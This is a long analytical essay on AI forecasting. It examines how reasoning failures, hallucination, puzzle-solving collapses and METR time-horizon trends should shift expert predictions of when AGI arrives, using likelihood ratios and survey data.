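These experts knew about all seven limitations by the summer of 2025, so a critic who points out that language models make things up tells them nothing new. Many of them expected hallucination to last. Some thought search tools and automatic checking would reduce it enough that only a minority would still call it serious, while others expected it to remain a problem in medicine and law.

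The experts were much more confident about memory. They broadly agreed that it is solvable and disagreed mainly about how soon and how completely. If models still have serious trouble with memory in 2030, most of the panel will have underestimated how long the problem would last, and they should revise their forecasts. They would have less reason to do so if metacognition (a model's grasp of what it knows and doesn't know) were still poor, because many of them called it the core unsolved problem. One wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL" (reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers).

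Patel's complaint that models forget what they learn on the job could count as a memory problem, which the median expert expected 20% of the panel to call serious in 2030, or as a continual learning problem, for which the figure was 55%. It is therefore hard to say how much the panel had allowed for this limitation.

The car wash question is closest to shallow reasoning. One expert expected AI to become superhuman in closed domains such as mathematics and code, but thought that "robust informal reasoning about the messy open world" would probably need new architectural breakthroughs. This describes the car wash failure well and was written months before the question went viral, so it is fair to say that this expert had counted it. That doesn't mean the rest of the panel had, and the median prediction suggests that most experts expected shallow reasoning to be less of a problem by 2030.

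Some obstacles rarely came up. When the same survey asked whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, a few respondents with low forecasts doubted that training could take a model beyond human experts, because someone has to create problems that reward it for surpassing them. Respondents with high forecasts hardly ever discussed this. Many low forecasters also emphasised that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, which the high forecasters mostly ignored. The high forecasters instead cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one, which the low forecasters generally left out or dismissed.

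A forecaster who leaves something out of a 92-word explanation may still have considered it, since people tend to write down the reasons that support their forecast. But if someone gives a high forecast and never mentions an obstacle, their explanation gives no evidence that they took it into account.

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Computer scientists presumably know more than economists about how current models fail, so if detailed knowledge of those failures had a large effect on forecasts, we would expect the two groups' forecasts to differ.

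AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, asked a more general question in a survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents had therefore already accepted the critics' claim that something is missing. The question was not about when AGI would arrive, so respondents who doubted scaling could still expect another approach to produce it within ten years.

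### Different reasons for the same date

A single probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it, as the forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems illustrate. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some experts gave low numbers because they thought language models couldn't invent the necessary concepts. Others pointed out that the rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize, which made the early dates almost impossible however good AI became. In November 2026, more than a year after the survey, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems. The proof gave the first group good reason to reconsider what AI can't do, but the second group's argument didn't depend on AI's limits.

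A median also combines people who have counted a failure with people who haven't. Suppose ten panellists all give a 40% chance of AGI by 2040. Five have already allowed for some weakness in current models and would otherwise have said 50%. The other five have never thought about it. If a critic describes the weakness, and it has a likelihood ratio of 2/3, the first five should stay at 40% and the others should fall to 31%, which would lower the panel's average to about 35%. Half the panel could correctly reply that they already knew about the weakness, but nobody could tell from the original forecasts which half.

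Real panels disagree far more than this. For LEAP questions that let forecasters express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. The median may therefore represent a combination of views that very few forecasters hold.

In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The same panel's median date for AGI is 20 years later. The experts must think that AGI requires much more than competent programming, or that progress will become much harder once AI can do such tasks. Either way, they have allowed a lot of time for obstacles.

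Forecasters may even have allowed too much for present limitations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 33% accuracy on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score on one recent set soon after the survey closed.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

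LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

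The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would in 2030 choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose, adapting titotal's numbers, that she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If she instead estimated the share at 23%, with the same expectations about the panel, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. If she expected just 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" in a slower world, an estimate of 23% would imply a probability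 of about 21%.

Many respondents may have ignored all this and given their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected its report after talking to titotal, but defended asking about the panel. It argued that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that some experts will say progress was rapid whatever happens, so it is useful to have experts predict their peers' answers. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answer a probability of rapid progress. The institute also argued that its main findings didn't depend on this question, and titotal agreed that the problem didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

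A reader of titotal's post raised another objection, that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow", because there was no lower option. But one of the report's authors said some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved.

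This disagreement makes it hard to tell from the scenarios which limitations people have counted. Two experts may expect the same systems in 2030 but choose different scenarios because they disagree about what AI can do today. Parts of the slow scenario are also out of date. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs. The Forecasting Research Institute was still using the scenarios in mid-2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes AI in the slow scenario as "merely a capable assistant to human workers", which sounds much less impressive than the full description.

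### The critics' own dates

Critics of short timelines often expect AGI fairly soon themselves. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, observes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now both give dates three to twenty years away. She recalls that in 2016, arguing for more than a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036 took an 8,500-word essay. Sceptics such as Marcus and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, now speak of roughly ten years.

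These remarks are less precise than survey answers, since "ten years" comes with no probability and no exact definition of what would arrive. LeCun has also told people to doubt anyone who promises to deliver AGI in ten years, including him. His date may be closer to a research goal than to a median estimate.

Both sides also discuss many of the same missing abilities. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarises January 2026 interviews with LeCun and the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The topics included continual learning, long-term planning, robustness and world models (a system's internal models of how the world works). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI needs breakthroughs in continual learning, world models and reasoning, but he said in August 2025 that it might arrive in five to ten years. If a critic told him that models can't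 learn on the job, he could reasonably reply that he had already allowed for that in his forecast.

The contrast is sharper between different groups of forecasters. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. This group probably leans toward early dates, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on its dangers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to a new forecasting survey, reports that participants in the 2025 round had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*,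 most respondents also expected AGI-like systems within a few years. But a room of computational physicists laughed in 2025 when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes".

Different definitions don't seem to explain the 17-year gap between the median dates given by the safety leaders and LEAP's experts. The safety leaders estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Unlike LEAP's definition, this includes physical work, and one respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. In other ways, their definition is easier to meet. It leaves out up to a tenth of roles, whereas LEAP's covers every desk job, and it doesn't require a commercial product or a panel's agreement. Matching the definitions could move the dates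 in either direction, but it would have to move them a long way to close the gap.

Taken literally, a critic's "ten years" from 2025 means 2035, which is much closer to the safety leaders' median than to that of LEAP's experts. On dates alone, the best-known critics disagree more with the median expert than with the people who worry most about AGI. The median LEAP expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring this expert to even odds for that year, but the expert's median date would still be six years later than the median safety leader's.

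## How much a reasoning failure should change a forecast

Evidence against early arrival works the same way, except that its likelihood ratio is below 1. Take the forecaster who gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036, or odds of 2 to 3, and suppose she learns of a reasoning failure that she hadn't already counted. How far she should move depends on what she has learned:

| What she learns | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
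|---|---|---|
| A model made an isolated slip | 0.95 | 39% |
| A failure has lasted, although early arrival predicted a fix | 0.5 | 25% |
| There is strong evidence of a ceiling on current methods | 0.1 | 6% |

These ratios are illustrative. Nobody can measure them, but it is possible to say what would justify each one.

An isolated slip is almost certain if transformative AI is far away and very likely, perhaps 95%, if it is near, because systems will probably still make silly mistakes a few years before the milestone. A ratio of 0.5 requires a reason to think that someone would probably have fixed the failure by now if AI were on course for 2036. The forecaster in the earlier example had such a reason, since she thought the failure was only half as likely to last if AI was going to arrive early. A ratio of 0.1 requires something very surprising if AI were on course, such as an ability that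 doesn't improve at all after companies have tried several new training methods and ten times as much computing power. She might give that a 5% chance if transformative AI will arrive by 2036 and 50% if it won't.

### Why a striking failure can be weak evidence

Critics look for failures, and anyone who looks long enough will find one. Suppose a model close to the milestone would answer 99% of everyday questions correctly, and a model far from it would answer 98%. If a critic asks 100 questions, the chance of at least one mistake is 63% for the better model and 87% for the worse one, a ratio of about 0.7. If the critic asks 500 questions, both chances are above 99%, so finding a mistake is almost no evidence of how close the model is. The number of mistakes would still be useful, since the better model should make about five and the worse one about ten.

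A forecaster therefore needs to know how many questions the critic tried. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2020, they published all of their roughly 150 examples, as Marcus recounts in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). People who post screenshots on social media rarely say how many questions they tried.

Several failures can also have the same cause. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 0.8 each would take the forecaster from 40% to 7%. If all ten come from one underlying weakness, she should apply the ratio about once, which takes her to 35%. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, cite research that traces trouble with counting, reordering and replacing letters partly to this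 design. A long list of misspelled, miscounted and reversed words may therefore be evidence of only one limitation.

Sometimes a model fails a test because of how the question is worded rather than a lack of ability. Marcus gave GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and counted its answer, "Spanish", as an error. In *My Bet*, from June 2022, Scott Alexander pointed out that Americans who grew up speaking English don't usually say they are fluent in it, so a model trained to continue text had good reason to write "Spanish". When he reworded the prompt to ask about the first language of someone from Trenton, a newer version of GPT-3 answered "English".

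### When a failure deserves its full weight

A failure should change a forecast more if it persists in larger models and under new training methods, because forecasters who predict early dates expect these to fix it. It should also change the forecast more if a theory explains it, since the theory gives a reason to expect the failure in models nobody has built yet. But even a permanent failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the milestone doesn't depend on the missing ability. Almost no human can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, but this has done little to hold back science because people can use paper.

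The reversal curse meets the first two conditions much better than the third. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't work out that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A plausible explanation, reported by Song and colleagues, is that these models learn by predicting the next word and so learn each fact in one direction. BERT, an older model that learns from the words on both sides of a gap, doesn't have the problem. Some researchers argue that scale alone won't remove the reversal curse, because most facts are too rare in the training data to appear in both directions.

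The reversal curse should barely change a forecast, even though Song and colleagues still listed it as a fundamental failure in early 2026. It affects facts that a model has to recall from training, and adding reversed sentences to the training data reduces it. Models can usually reverse a statement that is in their context, so a system that can search for information or read its own notes can avoid much of the problem.

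The survey by Song and colleagues covers dozens of other failures of three types: those fundamental to how the models work, those that appear only in particular fields, and lapses in robustness, where a small change to a question produces a worse answer. These categories are a useful start for choosing a ratio, but "fundamental" in the survey means that a failure is widespread and rooted in the models' design or training, which doesn't rule out a fix. The list also overstates the number of independent obstacles, since the same few explanations, such as next-word training and a lack of physical experience, recur throughout. The survey also lags behind the technology, since the models it describes as state of the art in physics, o1 and o3-mini, were about a year old when it came out.

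### What happened to the failures that Marcus cited

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had continued badly. For example, GPT-2 gave the total as five after a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. That August, he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3, including a story in which a person added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, drank it and died.

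In *My Bet*, Alexander tried the newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that GPT-3 had failed. It got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the others. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), GPT-4 answered all fifteen correctly. Newer models also solved some later examples. GPT-4o left out several states when Marcus asked it for a table of US states, but *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, listed all fifty.

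Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the questions that the older models got wrong, so he couldn't have seen whether the new model had become worse at others. Retesting only the failures can also make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a model answers each of twenty questions correctly half the time, at random. It will fail about ten, and about five of those will look "fixed" on a retest even if the model hasn't changed. When Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 questions on the newer version, he found a smaller improvement and some backsliding. But chance can't explain GPT-4's perfect score, because a model that was right half the time would get all fifteen questions right only about once in 33,000 attempts.

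In 2022, image generators often put the right objects in a picture but combined them wrongly. A request for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick might produce an astronaut wearing lipstick. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor thought a real solution might require human-level AI, and the two bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best image generator could get at least three of the prompts exactly right, with ten tries at each.

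*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's account of the result, gives the scores over the three years:

| Date | Best model tested | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | A data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | The same company |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
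| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's judge |

Alexander prematurely declared victory in September 2022, when he gave Imagen a score of three out of five. According to *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded the bet in 2025 but complained about Alexander's behavior, partly because Alexander had slightly changed the terms.

Alexander was right that the failure would go away without a completely new kind of AI, but it took between two and a half and three years, not the few months he expected. Other people made the same mistake. A prediction market gave a 62% chance that the labelling company would award him the win in its check at the end of 2023, but the company didn't. A forecaster who had treated this failure as evidence but expected a quick fix should have moved her dates slightly later in 2023 and 2024, then earlier again in 2025.

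These cases justify a ratio close to 1 for a new example of the same type, since most of the earlier ones disappeared within about three years. They are less informative about weaknesses that nobody can test with a one-line prompt, such as unreliability over weeks of work, because critics rarely list such weaknesses.

Marcus and Alexander also disagreed less about failures than their exchanges suggest. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning errors in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. An outcome that both sides think likely can't do much to settle their argument. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accepted that language models still had some room to improve and said the real controversy was whether that improvement would be enough.

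### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which appeared to show a limit on what reasoning models can do. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents had to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor could be with someone else's agent unless their own was present.

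The models attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size, and a program checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon fell close to zero. As they approached that point, the models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

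*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had measured the wrong thing. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible because the boat held only three people, yet models scored zero for failing to solve them. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped deliberately, and one wrote that it would leave out the rest "to avoid making this too long". Long answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though the test included few trials.

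Some of these objections held up better than others. Lawsen's own corrected estimate was that models would run out of space only at 12 or 13 disks, well past the size at which accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, and pointed out that with eight disks, models typically made their first mistake about 40 moves into the 255-move solution.

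Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four, and struggled mainly when four or five pairs had to cross in a boat that held three. But it failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested up to eight disks, and no model ran out of space. The test format therefore explains much of the River Crossing result, but not the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

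Later work offers a different explanation for that collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) relabelled the disks at random so that models couldn't rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the curve matched what accumulating small random errors would produce. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine puzzles, puts more emphasis on how long a model can keep track of a puzzle's state.

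If small errors are the main problem, checking each move should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call to a language model for each move and repeated it until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the wrong votes all go to a single alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is

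1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and no voting, a model would almost certainly make an error within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives it about a 34% chance of completing all million moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four raises that to about 99%. The system of Meyerson and colleagues made no errors. But they had divided the task into steps themselves, so they showed that language models can reliably carry out a very long plan, not that the models can make one.

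Much stronger models still showed the collapse in 2026, but only when they had to work without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time, where finding each new term required all the earlier ones. With 15 earlier terms, two frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, scored 10 and 6 out of 10. With 127, each scored 3 out of 100. When they could write and run code, Sol 5.6 scored 50 out of 50 and Opus 4.8 scored 49.

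How much this matters depends on the milestone. A company that automates its programming will let its models run code, so for the Automated Coder milestone the ratio should be close to 1. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to test reasoning, and asked how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. But Koplow and colleagues found that models that failed nearly every long problem on their own could write programs that solved nearly all of them. This result is less reassuring for work that nobody knows how to turn into a program, such as tracking what each side has conceded in a long negotiation.

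A forecaster who read the Apple paper when it came out knew none of this, but she could have allowed for the chance that the ceiling wasn't real. Suppose she put the probability of a real ceiling at 5% given arrival by 2036 and 50% otherwise. Suppose she also thought that, without a real ceiling, there was a 30% chance that someone would publish a paper that seemed to show one. The probability of seeing such a paper is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335 given arrival by 2036 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 otherwise. The ratio is about 0.5, so she should have moved from 40% to about 26%, not 6%. If she later decided that the paper was no evidence of a ceiling, she should have gone back to 40%.

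### Models that guess when they don't know

It is harder to decide how much weight to give to models that guess. A model's guessing rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

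Language models have always made things up, but a rate of 4% shows that a company can already build one that seldom guesses. That is strong evidence against a ceiling, and it suggests that some companies have chosen to tolerate guessing or have given it a low priority. However, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index and still guessed more often, so greater general ability doesn't automatically solve the problem.

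A company could end up with a model that guesses because of how training scores its answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is more than zero whenever *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*). With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing scores better only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, only above 75%.

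However, a low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model can tell which of its answers are guesses. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, which is a guessing rate of 60%. Its developers then train it to decline 20 more. If the 20 answers it gives up were all wrong, it still has 60 right and now only 4 wrong, so it could evidently tell which answers were guesses. If it can't tell, it will give up right and wrong answers in proportion, leaving about 46 right and 18 wrong. Its guessing rate still falls to 33%, although its judgement is no better than before.

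Researchers could distinguish these cases by changing the penalty for wrong answers and recording how many right answers each model loses. If a model avoids most of its wrong answers while losing few right ones, its guessing is a design choice and should barely affect a forecast. If it loses many right answers, it lacks an ability that AGI probably needs, and a forecaster who expected a fix by now should use a ratio closer to 0.5. Even a model that passes this test might not detect a wrong assumption halfway through a month-long project. The panel's experts seem to have had something like this in mind when they expected poor metacognition to outlast hallucination.

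### Telling a patch from a general fix

Marcus has a good reply to the record of fixed examples. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* he argued that what matters is whether the general phenomenon recurs, not whether a model still fails on the exact words he and Davis used. He repeated the point in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), where he conceded that Alexander had won his bet but objected that a company can collect training data for any known problem without finding a general solution. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, and he found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour.

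Alexander accepts part of this. He gives the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot that would answer "Hello" in the middle of a conversation as if it had just begun. A programmer could easily fix that, but ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. He also found that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a more complicated scene with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper. Song and colleagues describe the same pattern in tests of whether models understand what people believe. Newer models pass many of the standard tests that GPT-3 failed, but small changes to the questions can still make them fail.

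If a company has only patched an example, the fix should hardly raise a forecast, just as the example alone should hardly have lowered it. The best way to check whether the fix goes further is to test the model on new questions of the same type and difficulty. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, did this for school mathematics by turning well-known word problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. Models generally did worse on the new versions, and adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. School problems are no longer much of a challenge for models that can prove research-level theorems, but in early 2026 a prominent, misleading detail in the car wash question still led most of the models tested to the wrong answer.

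Even a few new questions can be enough to distinguish a general fix from a patch. Suppose a model now solves every problem in a published set, and its accuracy on new problems would be 50% after a patch but 95% after a general fix. If it gets 18 of 20 new problems right, the likelihood ratio in favour of a general fix is more than 1,000 to 1. The problems have to differ substantially from one another, because twenty versions of one template are closer to a single test. They also have to be new to the model, which outsiders can't easily check when companies keep their training data secret.

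GPT-4o's improvement at drawing appears to have been more than a fix for particular prompts. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander replied to Marcus that the model also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own testing supports this. He asked GPT-4o for a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, which wasn't one of the five prompts in the bet, and the model drew it correctly. It failed on more complicated scenes or unusual bodies. The ability had become more general but still had a limit, and a forecaster would want to know how quickly that limit moves with each new model.

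A reader of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* suggested that if a whole class of problems will stay hard for language models, critics should be able to show this by building a benchmark that the models keep failing year after year. Critics could also record how long it takes them to find a failure. Marcus expects that at the end of 2027 it will be easy to find cases where image generators get parts and wholes wrong. If he again finds six in an hour, the models have hardly improved, but if he needs a week, they have improved a great deal even though they still fail.

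## Limitations in forecasts that extend a trend

A forecaster who fits a curve to past progress doesn't have to choose a likelihood ratio for every failure, because the failures have already lowered the numbers she is fitting. Suppose a programming job takes ten hours by hand and five with an AI model, two to produce the code and three to find and fix the model's mistakes. The speed-up of 2x already includes the time spent on mistakes. Without them it would be 5x. A critic who starts from 2x and adds another three hours for mistakes counts those hours twice, and gets an eight-hour job and a speed-up of only 1.25x.

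But extending the curve also assumes that failures will keep shrinking along with everything else, and it accounts for them correctly only if they do. For the speed-up to reach 20x, the whole job has to take half an hour, so the time lost to mistakes has to fall from three hours to less than thirty minutes. If the model writes code ever faster but three hours are still lost to mistakes, the speed-up can never exceed about 3.3x.

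Halstead argued that the uplift trend already reflects weak judgement and poor alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend), but he allowed for this exception. In the AI Futures Project's August update, he suggested that these qualities and technical skill might be "gross complements", meaning that more of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other. If judgement and alignment also lag, he said, companies could become "alignment bottlenecked".

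A trend can also mislead if the measurements come from tasks where the failure never appears, or if past growth depended on something that is running out. Critics have raised both worries about METR's time horizon, the best-known trend in AI forecasting.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model takes, since a model that succeeds usually works several times faster than a person.

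The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours then has an 80% horizon of 10 hours, because raising the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1 takes two halvings of the task length. Its 99% horizon is only about 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks, but it has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If they do, requiring 80% success delays the forecast date by the time it takes the horizon to double a fixed number of times, which is twice in this example.

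A model can have a long 50% horizon and still fail consistently at particular kinds of work, because its success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has struggled to find hard enough tasks. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,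 2026) presented results from a new set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

That rate is about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January data, had already found tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their computing power. 80,000 Hours made a similar argument about the time models spend thinking. It attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to longer thinking, and some of METR's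 longer tasks already cost about as much per hour as a human engineer. The best reply, also from 80,000 Hours, is that companies have usually found something else to scale up when one method stopped producing gains. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats its estimates of human working time as exact, although some rest on a few attempts or on guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these uncertainties and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

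Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked, but the growth from 5 hours to a week was well above the 2-to-30-minute range.

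The bigger limitation is the kind of task measured. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Because the original tasks contain no vague requests, a model that misunderstands such requests loses few points on them. A critic who adds a delay for this weakness to a forecast built on those tasks therefore isn't counting it twice.

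### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizon to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, its milestone for the full automation of programming. The model calculates progress from *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Its estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires was based on a chosen value for the horizon such a system would have.

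Nobody knows what horizon the milestone requires. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. With a doubling time of four months and steady exponential growth, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. It's also possible that no finite horizon would be enough, because an AI that can complete long, tidy tasks may still be unable to do the whole job.

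*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. Revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it reaches the milestone. Customers pay for work that helps them, so revenue partly reflects failures that don't appear in METR's tasks. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

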